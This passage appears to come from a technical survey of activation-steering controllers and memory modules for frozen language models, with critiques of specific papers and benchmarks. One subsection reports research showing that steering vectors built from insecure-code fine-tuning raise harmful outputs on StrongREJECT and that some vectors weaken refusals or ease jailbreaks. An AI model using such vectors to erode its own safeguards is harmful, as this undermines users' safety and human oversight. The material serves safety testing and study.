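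The printed loss gives a reason to doubt this. Let $z$ be the output of the controller's 1,024 hidden units. The two outputs are then

$$s=u\cdot z+b,\qquad w=\sigma(Vz+c)$$

where $u$ and $b$ are the parameters that produce $s$, $V$ and $c$ are those that produce the layer weights, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The loss contains $s$ but not $w$. Changing $V$ or $c$ has no effect on $s$, so

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial V}=0,\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial c}=0$$

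Gradient descent on this loss therefore leaves $V$ and $c$ at their random starting values. Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge that they do not supervise the layer weights directly, but say that the controller learns them implicitly through the shared hidden units. Training does change those units, and so changes the layer weights, but the loss does not reward layer weights that produce better refusals.

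Hegazy and colleagues report an average weight of 0.509, which fits this account. Networks usually start with small random parameters centred on zero, and the sigmoid of zero is 0.5.

An untrained output could also produce the patterns in the plot. Each layer's weight is a different random mixture of the same 1,024 units, so some layers will have consistently higher weights than others. Different kinds of harmful prompt activate different units, so the pattern will also vary with the kind of harm. Hegazy and colleagues report similar patterns across several training runs. This is evidence against the explanation only if the runs started with different random parameters, because runs that started with the same ones would share a pattern anyway.

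An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system, could test whether the layer weights matter. It would keep the learned $s$, fix every layer weight at 0.5, and check whether the model refuses fewer harmful prompts. The average weight would hardly change, so a large drop in refusals would suggest that the way the push is distributed across the layers matters.

Even a large drop would be compatible with an untrained $V$, because an uneven pattern of weights across layers may work better than a uniform one even if it arose by chance. To find out whether training contributed, one could shuffle the weights among the layers, or replace $V$ with several new random matrices, and measure refusals again. If the random versions did as well as the original, the particular pattern would not matter. The released code may also use a loss term that the printed formula omits. Comparing $V$ before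 and after training would show whether training changed it.

A loss that depends on the steered model's answers would train the layer weights properly. By the chain rule, its gradient for each weight is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_l}=s\,\alpha\;d\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h'_l}$$

which is generally not zero. Calculating it requires passing gradients back through the frozen model, which takes more memory and time than training on stored hidden states.

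Even if the weights were properly trained, a high $w_l$ would mean only that the controller adds more of the refusal direction at layer $l$, not that the model detects harm there. The sizes of the weights also have no meaning by themselves, because doubling all of them and halving $s$ would leave every change the same. The most useful number to log is $s$, since the loss does train it to separate harmful from harmless prompts. An operator can also set $s$ to zero and rerun the prompt to see whether the controller caused a refusal.

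### When a narrow vector has broad effects

A steering vector can change more than the intended behaviour. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, a result known as emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou et al., 2026) showed that a steering vector can have the same effect without changing the weights.

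They first fine-tuned a copy of a model on insecure code. They then ran the copy and the original on the same 6,000 programming requests and averaged the differences between their hidden states. Finally, they added this average to the original model at a few layers, while it processed the prompt and generated the first few tokens of its answer. The table gives the percentage of answers to StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, that a judge model rated both harmful and coherent:

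| Model | Original | Fine-tuned copy | Original with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

The vector is an average of what fine-tuning changed, so it is not surprising that it carried over some of the effects. But in all six models tested, including two smaller ones, steering with it produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning did. These harmful answers also contained fewer stray references to code, so a reader would be less likely to guess where the behaviour came from.

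Vectors made in the same way from fine-tuning on *secure* code caused no comparable increase. But Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusals and vectors meant to improve formatting made models easier to jailbreak. So neither a vector's label nor the data behind it is enough to show that it is safe.

The effect of steering strength could also mislead a tester. With Qwen3.5-27B, harmful answers rose from 0.3% at $\alpha=1$ to 37.4% at $\alpha=2.5$, then fell to zero at $\alpha=5$, where only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent enough to count. A tester who looked only at the rate of harmful answers might conclude that the strongest setting was as safe as no steering, and one who tested only $\alpha=1$ would miss the problem. Safety tests of a steered model need to cover the range of strengths that an operator or controller can apply, and to score coherence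 separately.

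## Controllers that remember between turns

The controllers described so far compute their changes from the current request alone. A stateful controller also keeps a vector or matrix that it updates as text arrives, so the same question can produce different changes to the model's hidden states after different conversations. This state usually has a fixed size, so reading it takes no longer after ten thousand messages than after ten. How much of a conversation remains usable depends on how the controller updates the state and on whether the frozen model can use what the controller reads from it.

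### Storing pairs in a matrix

A matrix $S$ can store pairs of vectors called keys and values, which play the same roles as in attention. Attention keeps every pair separately, whereas $S$ holds them all in one sum. To store a value $v$ under a key $k$ of length 1, a program adds the product $vk^\top$ to $S$. Multiplying $S$ by $k$ then returns $v$.

Plain addition goes wrong when information changes. Suppose that the key $(1,0)$ stands for "where the meeting is", the value $(1,0)$ for room A and the value $(0,1)$ for room B. If the meeting moves from A to B and the program adds both pairs, the matrix returns $(1,1)$, a mixture of the two rooms. The delta rule avoids this by first reading what the matrix returns for the key and then writing only the error:

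$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The number $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the write. The error here is $(0,1)-(1,0)=(-1,1)$. With $\beta_t=1$, the matrix returns $(0,1)$ after the write, which is room B.

*Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) points out that this update is one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, $\tfrac12\lVert v_t-Sk_t\rVert^2$. The matrix therefore learns while the system runs, but the model's weights do not change. *MemBodied* (2026) applies the idea of a small, fast-changing memory beside slowly trained weights to robot control, and traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1992.

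Error correction can matter a great deal. When *Federated Nested Learning* (2026) replaced the delta rule with plain accumulation in a language model's memory, perplexity rose from 29.82 to 1,576. Such a large rise suggests that the memory was disrupting the model's predictions, because a memory that merely failed to help would have raised perplexity less.

The delta rule corrects the value for one key but can change the values for others. Suppose the matrix holds only room A, under the key $(1,0)$, and the program now writes the value $(0,1)$ under the overlapping key $(0.6,0.8)$ with $\beta=1$. The new key returns the correct value, but the old key now returns $(0.64,0.6)$ instead of $(1,0)$. Writing under one key leaves another key's value unchanged only if the two keys are perpendicular, and a matrix with eight columns can have at most eight mutually perpendicular keys.

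### How δ-mem works

Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *δ-mem*, attached matrices of this kind to the attention layers of frozen models. Each matrix is 8×8. For every token, the module in a layer goes through four steps:

1. It projects the token's hidden state $h_t$ to a memory query $q^m_t$, a key $k^m_t$ and a value $v^m_t$, each with eight numbers, and scales the query and the key to length 1.
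2. It reads the matrix left by the previous token: $r_t=S_{t-1}q^m_t$.
3. It turns $r_t$ into two corrections, one for the layer's attention query and one for its attention output.
4. It writes the new key and value into the matrix by error correction.

The corrections in step 3 are

$$\tilde q_t=q_t+\tfrac{\alpha}{8}\,W_q^{\Delta}r_t,\qquad \tilde o_t=o_t+\tfrac{\alpha}{8}\,W_o^{\Delta}r_t$$

where $q_t$ and $o_t$ are the frozen layer's own attention query and output, $W_q^\Delta$ and $W_o^\Delta$ are trained matrices, and $\alpha$ is 16. Changing the query affects which earlier tokens the model attends to, while changing the output adds information directly. LoRA also makes a low-rank correction, but LoRA's depends only on the layer's current input. In δ-mem the trained matrices stay fixed and $r_t$ varies with the history. If $S$ is all zeros, $r_t$ is zero too and the layer computes exactly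 what it did before.

The write in step 4 adds forgetting to the delta rule:

$$S_t=\mathrm{Diag}(\lambda_t)\,S_{t-1}+\mathrm{Diag}(\beta_t)\,(v^m_t-S_{t-1}k^m_t)\,(k^m_t)^\top,\qquad \lambda_t=1-\beta_t$$

Here $\beta_t$ contains eight numbers between 0 and 1, which the module computes from the hidden state. Each row of the matrix has its own number, so some rows can keep old content while others take in new content.

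For Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, δ-mem trains 4.87 million parameters, or 0.12% of the model's size. That count fits one module per layer, so the "8×8 state" is 36 matrices containing 2,304 numbers in total. Lei and colleagues trained the modules on 2,219 examples from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. For each example, the modules first wrote the paper into their matrices. The frozen model then received only the question, and training adjusted the modules to make the correct answer more likely.

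Lei and colleagues also tried two other ways of writing to memory. One averages the hidden states of a whole message and writes once per message, which smooths out noise but loses detail. The other keeps four matrices side by side to reduce interference.

### What happens when forgetting is tied to writing

Setting $\lambda_t=1-\beta_t$ has a side effect. Suppose that the module writes the same value $v$ under the same key $k$ again and again, with the same $\beta$ for every row. Multiplying the update by $k$ gives

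$$S_tk=(1-\beta)S_{t-1}k+\beta(v-S_{t-1}k)=(1-2\beta)S_{t-1}k+\beta v$$

Each update shrinks the old content twice, once through forgetting and once through error correction. The matrix therefore settles at $S_tk=v/2$, half the intended value. If $v$ is 4 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the stored number goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2. With $\beta=0.75$, it goes from 0 to 3, 1.5 and 2.25, alternating above and below 2 as it converges.

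The missing half does little harm in itself, because the trained matrices that follow the read can double everything, but they cannot correct for how often a value was written. With $\beta=0.25$, a value written once is read back at a quarter of its size, and one written many times at half. The memory therefore suits a preference that a user keeps returning to better than a name the user mentions once.

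Unrelated text also weakens the memory. Each write under a perpendicular key multiplies the old content by $1-\beta$. For a memory to keep half its strength over 1,000 such writes, $\beta$ must average about 0.0007, and a write that weak stores almost nothing. The module therefore has to write strongly at a few important tokens and barely at all elsewhere. It can learn to do this because $\beta_t$ depends on the hidden state, but one gate still controls both erasing and writing. *Gated Slot Attention-2* describes a newer variant, GDN2, which separates the two.

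### The comparison on Qwen3-4B

Lei and colleagues compared δ-mem with other kinds of memory on five benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, and LoCoMo asks about long conversations. MemoryAgentBench combines several tests on long histories. The HotpotQA column gives exact matches. BM25 is the keyword search described earlier, MemoryBank keeps written notes, and Context2LoRA is a trained adapter without a changing state.

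| | IFEval | HotpotQA | GPQA-Diamond | MemoryAgentBench | LoCoMo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 81.89 | 42.35 | 39.39 | 29.54 | 40.79 | 46.79 |
| BM25 retrieval | – | 40.35 | – | 24.49 | 36.68 | 44.56 |
| MemoryBank | – | – | – | 17.65 | 38.14 | 43.88 |
| Context2LoRA | 76.71 | 37.85 | 29.29 | 32.53 | 48.11 | 44.90 |
| δ-mem, every token | 82.99 | 49.41 | 40.40 | 36.48 | 46.53 | 51.66 |
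| δ-mem, every message | 81.70 | 49.22 | 41.41 | 37.84 | 47.05 | 51.44 |
| δ-mem, four matrices | 81.52 | 46.86 | 37.37 | 38.85 | 49.12 | 50.74 |

Where the researchers did not run a test, they reused the frozen model's score, so only two of the scores in MemoryBank's average are its own. The five scores for writing at every token average 51.16, not the printed 51.66, which makes writing once per message the best version overall.

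δ-mem's lead of about 4.5 points over the frozen model is substantial for such a small addition. It also improved the average for Qwen3-8B, from 47.20 to 50.86, and for SmolLM3-3B, from 26.08 to 36.96. The cost is slower generation, because every token requires a read and a write, but GPU memory use barely changes.

The low scores of the rival methods are less informative. MLP Memory, which raised every score when Wei and colleagues tested their own system, averaged only 22.85 here and cut the IFEval score from 81.89 to 24.95. A drop that large on an instruction-following test suggests that the method was poorly suited to this set-up. The table is therefore not good evidence that retrieval or written notes are generally worse than a matrix.

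### How much of the gain is memory?

In these tests, the frozen model already had the history in its context. When Lei and colleagues removed it, the model's LoCoMo score fell from 40.79 to 3.49. The main comparison therefore measures whether δ-mem helps a model use text it can already read, and memory is only one way it might do that.

The δ-mem modules were also trained to answer questions briefly from documents, while BM25 and MemoryBank left the model untrained. On HotpotQA, the frozen SmolLM3-3B scored 1.67 for exact matches but 14.40 for partial matches, so many of its answers probably contained the right words in the wrong form. Context2LoRA, which is trained but carries nothing from one token to the next, raised the exact-match score to 30.28. The three versions of δ-mem scored between 24.90 and 31.61. Training alone also accounts for most of the average gain on this model.

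On Qwen3-4B, Context2LoRA lowered the average, even though it beat two of the three versions of δ-mem on LoCoMo. Something about δ-mem's design helps this model, but it may not be the memory, because a LoRA adapter differs from δ-mem in other ways too. A closer control would be a module of the same size, trained the same way, that computes $r_t$ from the current token instead of from the matrix.

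Results on two parts of MemoryAgentBench suggest that the matrices seem to carry a pattern shared by many examples better than a single corrected fact. In one part, the model sees many labelled examples, such as customer queries sorted by type, and then has to label new ones. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 26.14 to 50.50 with one write per message. In another part, the history contains facts that later text replaces, and the model has to use the new version. The score there rose only from 14.37 to 16.50, even though the delta rule is designed to replace old values with new ones. On Qwen3-8B, however, the labelling score rose much less, from 12.79 to 19.52.

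### When only the state is left

Removing the history from the context tests memory more directly, because only the matrices remain. In this test, exact matches on HotpotQA rose from 0.08% to 6.48%, and the LoCoMo score rose from 3.49 to 8.05. When the frozen model could read the text, it scored 42.35 on HotpotQA and 40.79 on LoCoMo.

Even the small gain on HotpotQA may not come entirely from memory. About a fifth of the questions ask for a comparison, such as which of two magazines started first, and the rest require a fact from one article to find another. Exact matches on the rest rose from 0.08% to 3.97%. Based on the overall score, the rate on comparison questions was about 16.5%. Roughly half of the gain therefore comes from comparison questions, which often name both possible answers, so a model could do fairly well by guessing in the right format. The researchers could have tested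 for this by loading the matrices from a different set of documents and checking whether the gain disappeared.

In *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, Jeong (2026) built six memories for Flan-T5-XL, a frozen model with 3 billion parameters, and compared each system with a copy whose memory was set to zero. The test used 639 LoCoMo questions, and the model received only the current turn and the memory. With a small memory, three designs recovered about 7% to 18% of the possible improvement, depending on how long ago the relevant fact had come up, and the other three recovered almost none. With ten times the capacity, all six recovered some of it.

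Jeong's score, however, counts improvements and ignores losses:

$$\rho=\frac{\max(0,\;F_{\text{mem}}-F_0)}{1-F_0}$$

$F_{\text{mem}}$ measures how well an answer matches the correct one with the memory, and $F_0$ measures the same with the memory set to zero. Suppose two answers each score 0.2 without memory, and memory raises one to 0.3 and lowers the other to 0.1. The average score is unchanged, but the average $\rho$ is 6.25%. Random changes to the answers could therefore account for part of the reported recall. Jeong also trained each design only once.

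A follow-up paper, *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (Jeong, 2026), applies the same designs to GPT-2, a model about 25 times smaller, and defines the score differently. Its figures still match the first paper's to two decimal places, so they do not count as independent confirmation.

### A state that combines clues

Haq (2026), in *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models*, ran a smaller but better controlled test. The system, Recursive SALM, wraps three trained parts around a frozen GPT-2 small. After each turn $D_t$, they compute

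$$e_t=\mathrm{Read}(D_t),\qquad z_{t+1}=\mathrm{Transition}(z_t,e_t),\qquad A_{t+1}=\mathrm{Write}(z_{t+1})$$

The read step runs the frozen model on the new turn alone and pools its hidden states into one vector. The transition step uses a GRU, a standard recurrent network, to combine this vector with the previous 64-number state $z_t$. The write step turns the new state into an adaptation $A_{t+1}$ of the model for the next turn. "Write" here means adapting the model, whereas in δ-mem it means storing something in the matrix.

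Haq tried several kinds of adaptation. The most accurate one used LoRA matrices with a gate for each of their 43 components:

$$W'=W+\gamma\,B\,\mathrm{Diag}\big(\tanh(W_gz_t+b_g)\big)A$$

$A$ and $B$ stay fixed after training, and the state sets how much of each component to add. This comes close to changing the weights, but another version leaves all the model's matrices unchanged and gives it four soft-prompt vectors instead.

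In the main task, the user has one of four secret codes: 19, 44, 90 or 93. Three turns each give a true clue, and the fourth asks for the code. The model sees only this question when it answers. For example, "greater than 30" leaves 44, 90 and 93, "even" leaves 44 and 90, and "greater than 58" leaves only 90. The last clue alone would leave both 90 and 93, so the system has to keep information from the earlier clues too.

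Haq trained on 256 such conversations and tested on 64 others, with three training runs for each version:

| | Correct codes |
|---|---|
| Gated LoRA, earlier clues only in the state | 89.1% |
| Soft prompt, earlier clues only in the state | 87.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA, all clues in the context | 88.0% |
| Gated LoRA, state set to zero | 31.2% |
| Gated LoRA, state from another conversation | 33.9% |
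| Frozen GPT-2, all clues in the context | 31.2% |

The first and third rows differ by 1.1 points, less than one conversation out of 64, so the state did about as well as the full text. The fourth and fifth rows show that the answers depended on the state and that it had to come from the right conversation. Always giving the most common code would have scored 34.4%. These results are much clearer evidence of memory than δ-mem's average, because the gain vanishes when the trained parts receive the wrong state, and training alone cannot explain that.

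The task is tiny, however. The state only has to track which of four known codes are still possible over three updates. The frozen GPT-2 couldn't solve the task even with the clues in its context, so the full-text comparison also depended on training. Haq did not test longer conversations or measure how much the state can hold.

### Words that training never included

In a second task, the user states a code word and asks for it in the next turn. The 64 test words did not appear in training. When Haq had the model rank the 64 candidates, the three main versions put the right word first 36% to 45% of the time, where chance is 1.6%. When the model had to produce the word, it succeeded 0% to 2.6% of the time. Ordinary LoRA with the word in its context copied it correctly every time.

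The state therefore carried information about the word, but usually not enough to make it the most likely of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Because it was trained on only 256 words, the write step probably learned to favour those words rather than to reproduce any given word. Longer training might help, since the ranking of unseen words was often still improving when training stopped.

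Wind (2026), in *Prometheus Mind*, met the same problem with Qwen3-4B. Wind first trained a network to turn a stored fact into a vector that would make the frozen model say that fact. The network worked for all 68 training facts but none of eight new ones. Wind then replaced the network's output with the answer token's row of the unembedding matrix, which the frozen model already uses to score that token. This worked for seven of the eight new facts. Eight facts is a very small test, but the fix makes sense because every token has such a row, whether or not it appeared in training.

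Prometheus Mind also stores facts separately instead of compressing them into a shared state. Small trained networks extract facts from the conversation and store each one in a labelled slot, such as "user, profession, architect". Other networks identify the slot a question refers to. The system then inserts the answer's vector at layer 35 of 36 as an extra key and value for attention, but only while the model generates its first token. When insertion continued past that token, the model repeated the inserted word endlessly.

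On Wind's own benchmark of 132 cases, the system answered 57.6% correctly. Its accuracy was 94.4% on the 54 easy cases, 45.2% on the 42 medium ones and 19.4% on the 36 hard ones, which leave words out or only imply who the subject is. Most errors in extracting facts came from choosing the wrong relation, such as "city" instead of "profession". The system can insert only one token, so it can answer "architect", if that is a single token, but not "New York".

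### Why a tendency is easier to carry than a fact

These failures could all be storage problems. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* shows that memory of a fact can fail even when the stored vector is retrieved intact. The method runs a frozen model on a few ordinary follow-up messages, with and without an earlier statement such as "I can't stand jazz music". It averages the resulting change in the late layers' hidden states and stores this shift in a matrix with the delta rule, using $\beta=1$ and no forgetting. Each shift is stored under a key that describes the conversation's topic. In a later session, the system adds the shift back when the topic matches, without any training.

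The experiments used 41 statements and two models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B. Twelve of the statements were facts, such as the name of the user's dog. When a later request needed a fact, the models used it correctly in a coherent reply at most 15% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% when the statement was in the context. Stronger steering made the results worse; for example, the 9B model repeated "Pepper" over and over when asked for the dog's name.

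General leanings carried over better. A judge model scored a reply $+1$ if it was coherent and fitted the user's preference and $-1$ if it was coherent and went against it. At moderate strength, the stored shift raised the average score by 0.20 for the smaller model and 0.11 for the larger one. Putting the statement itself in the context raised it by 0.72 and 0.81. At twice the strength, the original judge rated 61% and 41% of the replies incoherent, and the shift's benefit was no longer statistically clear. A panel of three other judge models, which was less strict about coherence, found a clear benefit at that strength. The effect was strong for statements about being vegetarian or an early riser and absent for those about having coeliac disease.

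The paper's explanation is that attention recomputes how a statement bears on each new question, while a stored shift is one fixed average. The average is useful for "I'm vegetarian", which pushes in roughly the same direction for every question about food. A dog's name matters at only one position in a few sentences, so averaging removes its connection to the question and leaves just a push to say the name. Logit lens results support this explanation, because the stored shift ranks the fact's word among the ten most likely tokens only in about the last sixth of the layers, where little computation remains to combine it with anything else.

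Subtracting an average can also lose whether the user likes or dislikes something. When the researcher computed the shift for a dislike of jazz by subtracting the opposite statement, "I'm a huge jazz fan", later replies moved away from jazz. Replies moved towards jazz when the researcher instead subtracted the average for similar statements about other kinds of music, because the shift then mostly encoded jazz itself. The same happened with every dislike tested, on both models. So someone has to check whether a stored preference shifts replies in the right direction before an operator relies on it.

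Vectors may still be able to hold exact facts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) finds that ordinary language models retain little of their input in the vectors that summarise it, but that other models can learn to form and read accurate memories. δ-mem and Recursive SALM also train the path from the state to the model, whereas a stored average has no trained path. But neither system has yet reliably reproduced an exact detail that was no longer in the context.

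### Stores that grow

A controller can keep a separate vector for each document or experience and compress only what it reads, so it doesn't have to fit everything into a fixed-size state. *Memorilla* (Fallahpour, Idehpour et al., 2026) stores one embedding for each piece of text. For every question, a trained module with 194 million parameters attends to all the embeddings and produces 16 soft-prompt vectors, which the frozen model receives with the question.

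With Qwen3-8B, Memorilla correctly classified 84.33% of the claims in a fact-checking benchmark, compared with 80.43% for the frozen model given the full text. But the module, unlike the frozen model, had been trained on the benchmark's training examples, so the difference again combines the effects of memory and training on the task. On PubMedQA, where the source text is only 324 tokens long, Memorilla scored 59%, while several methods that gave the model text scored 67% or more.

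Memorilla's results by question type fit the pattern for tendencies and facts. On questions about stories, it beat retrieval of 50 passages by 7.0 points for "how" questions and 4.9 for "why". Retrieval was ahead by 3.5 points for "who" and 2.9 for "which", where the answer is often a name the model can copy. Fallahpour and colleagues also say that Memorilla can lose fine factual detail.

In a text-based exploration game, the agent had eight memory vectors in addition to its full history in the context. An untrained memory module lowered the average success rate from 18.6% to 15.3%, but training the module with reinforcement learning raised it to 24.2%. The agent also went in circles less often. As with δ-mem, the memory helped the model use history that was already in its context.

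*Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi, 2026) describes a system that stores what a model learned from solving a problem. After each mathematics problem, the system trains a soft prompt of 20 vectors for ten steps. It has no answer key, so it rewards attempts that agree with the majority of the model's own answers. For a new problem, it retrieves the soft prompt from the most similar earlier problem, and the model answers both with and without it. If the two answers differ, a second model chooses between them.

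This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the 500 problems of MATH500 from 45% to 51.4%. Putting the worked solution to a similar problem in the context raised it only to 46.3%. The learned vectors seem to capture an approach that transfers better than the text of a single solution. However, the score depends heavily on how well the system chooses between answers. In a separate test without retrieval or a second model, even the best individual soft prompts left the Llama score at 45%, while always choosing the better of the answers with and without them would have given 55.4%. On a smaller set of problems, when the strongest soft prompts changed whether an answer was right, they made it wrong about a fifth of the time.

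### Removing one memory

Lei and colleagues recommend that systems built on δ-mem include ways to delete stored information. An operator can easily reset everything by setting the matrices to zero and clearing the key-value cache, which still holds the effects of earlier corrections. This restores the frozen model's original behaviour.

Removing a single fact is much harder. In the example with overlapping keys, the second write changed what the first key returned, and after thousands of writes no part of the matrix stores only one sentence. Writing a blank value under the old key would disturb every other memory whose key overlaps with it. The dependable method is to restore a state saved before the unwanted text and reprocess everything after it, so the operator has to keep saved states and a full transcript. If the user wanted the information gone, keeping it in the transcript defeats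 part of the purpose.

Stores with separate entries make this easier. Prometheus Mind can empty one slot, Memorilla can drop one document's embedding, and Dorovatas and colleagues' system can discard one soft prompt. Only Prometheus Mind's slots have labels that an operator can use to find the entry to remove. For the other two, the operator needs a separate record of the text or problem each vector came from.

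## Testing prompts against controllers on the same model

δ-mem scored higher than written notes in Lei and colleagues' comparison, but they had trained the δ-mem modules to answer questions and had given the model with notes no such training. Comparisons between prompts and steering can go wrong in the same way. A fair one runs both methods on the same model, aims both at the same behaviour, and takes similar care in setting them up. For steering, this mostly means choosing the strength. As in a prompt search, the researchers have to make that choice on one set of prompts and report results on another. They also have to score the quality of the answers. A model that replies "bridge bridge bridge" to every question expresses the concept of bridges very well.

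### One benchmark, three scores

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind that many later studies use. It covers two layers in each of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters). Each of these four settings has 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering methods learn a concept from 144 examples. Half are answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half are ordinary answers from the model itself. For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction goes before the user's request.

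The steering test uses ten everyday requests per concept. The model answers each request at 14 steering strengths. The researchers pick the best strength on five of the requests and report the score on the other five. A judge model gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it responds to the request ($r$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

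$$H=\frac{3}{\frac1c+\frac1r+\frac1f}$$

If any of the three is zero, so is $H$.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) scored answers from Gemma-2-9B this way. In one case they steered the model towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the request and 1 for fluency, so $H=3/(0.5+0.5+1)=1.5$. In another case they steered the model towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It described the sights of Beijing, and the judge gave it 2, 0 and 1, so $H=0$. An ordinary average would have given the two answers 1.67 and 1, even though the second didn't answer the question.

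Among the steering methods in AxBench is the mean difference, the basic steering vector described earlier. Wu and colleagues also introduced a trained one, ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction $w$ for both detecting a concept and producing it. During training, it gives each token $i$ a detection score and adds a multiple of $w$ to every hidden state:

$$d_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_i\cdot w),\qquad h_i'=h_i+\bar d\,w$$

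ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\bar d$ is the average of the $k$ highest detection scores in the text. If four tokens score 0, 4, 2 and 0 and $k=2$, then every token gets $3w$. Training adjusts $w$ so that the frozen model becomes more likely to produce the answers that include the concept. It also penalises detection scores outside the top $k$, which keeps scores low on most tokens. In use, ReFT-r1 adds $\alpha w$ at the chosen strength, as the mean difference does.

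These are the results at layer 20. The last column comes from a separate test of detection.

| Method | Steering, Gemma-2-2B | Steering, Gemma-2-9B | Detection, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.940 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.966 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.955 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.631 |
| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.933 |
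| Word counts | – | – | 0.904 |

Prompting clearly beat the steering methods, and its lead over ReFT-r1 was larger on the larger model. It won with less tuning, since it used one automatically written instruction while the steering methods were tuned over 14 strengths. The choice of concepts may have helped prompting, though. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues say lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and particular words are easy to name in a prompt.

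### Detecting a concept and producing it

In the detection test, each method scores texts for how strongly a concept is present. A method's result is the probability that it gives a text with the concept a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Some of the texts without the concept use a related word in a different sense, to make the test harder.

Methods that read hidden states did best. Over all four settings, the mean-difference method averaged 0.942, a linear probe 0.940 and ReFT-r1 0.938, and these scores did not differ statistically significantly. Prompting, which here meant asking the judge model to rate the text as 0, 1 or 2, averaged 0.929, but it used a different model and a much coarser scale. Counting words averaged 0.914, which suggests that most of the machine-written texts could be classified by their vocabulary alone.

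The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but nearly the worst for steering. A probe only needs a direction along which the two kinds of text differ, and later layers may make little use of that direction in computing the next word. So even if a probe detects deception reliably, for example, pushing hidden states along its direction may not make the model more honest.

### Did sparse autoencoders get a fair test?

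The sparse autoencoders described earlier break hidden states into features in two steps. An encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

$$z=\sigma(hW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=zW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the error in $\hat h$ plus a penalty on the number of active features. To steer with feature $f$, Jørgensen and Hansen set its activation to a chosen value $\alpha$ and keep the part of $h$ that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Written out, this amounts to

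$$h'=h+(\alpha-z_f)\,d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's row in the decoder matrix. A token on which the feature is already active therefore gets a smaller push.

Training uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means. AxBench used descriptions written by a language model. If a description is wrong, the feature will seem unable to steer the model even when it reliably steers it toward something else.

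Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the descriptions with tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share predicted best. They discarded rare tags and features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They then tuned each feature's strength separately, using 20 requests and cross-validation. On Gemma-2-9B, features with labels from several forums scored close to the LoRA result in AxBench, which is about three times what autoencoders had scored there. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, and still scored higher than the features.

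They call this a partial rebuttal, which is about right. It shows that bad labels limited how well autoencoders performed. But the procedure starts with features that work and then identifies what they are good for, while an operator usually starts with a behaviour and needs a feature for it. The 50 best matches are therefore little guide to an operator's chance of finding one. The same approach also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

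Their examples also show the judge making mistakes. When they steered Gemma towards Spain, it wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave the output 0 for the concept. Such errors lower the scores of outputs that express a concept indirectly, which steering may produce more often than an explicit instruction does.

### Copying what a prompt does

Much of the gap in AxBench came from how researchers had trained the vectors. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. Their method, RePS, trains a vector so that adding it to the hidden states makes the first answer more likely and removing its direction makes the second more likely. A single RePS vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.892, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1. RePS narrowed the gap with prompting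 on Gemma models up to 27 billion parameters.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, went further and used the prompt itself as the teacher. A prompt acts on the answer only by changing hidden states, so its effect can be calculated exactly. They run the model twice over the same answer $y$, once after a prompt $x'$ that includes the steering instruction and once after the plain prompt $x$, and subtract:

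$$\Delta_i=h_i(x',y)-h_i(x,y)$$

A prompt instructing Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic changed some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all. The changes were largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn either flattering or neutral.

Constant steering can't reproduce this pattern. Suppose a prompt moves five tokens along one direction by 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The closest constant is the average, 1, which leaves errors of 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1. The squared errors add up to 20, compared with 25 without steering. So the best constant vector reduces the squared error by only a fifth, and it shifts four tokens that the prompt left alone.

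Their controller calculates a separate strength for each token from that token's hidden state:

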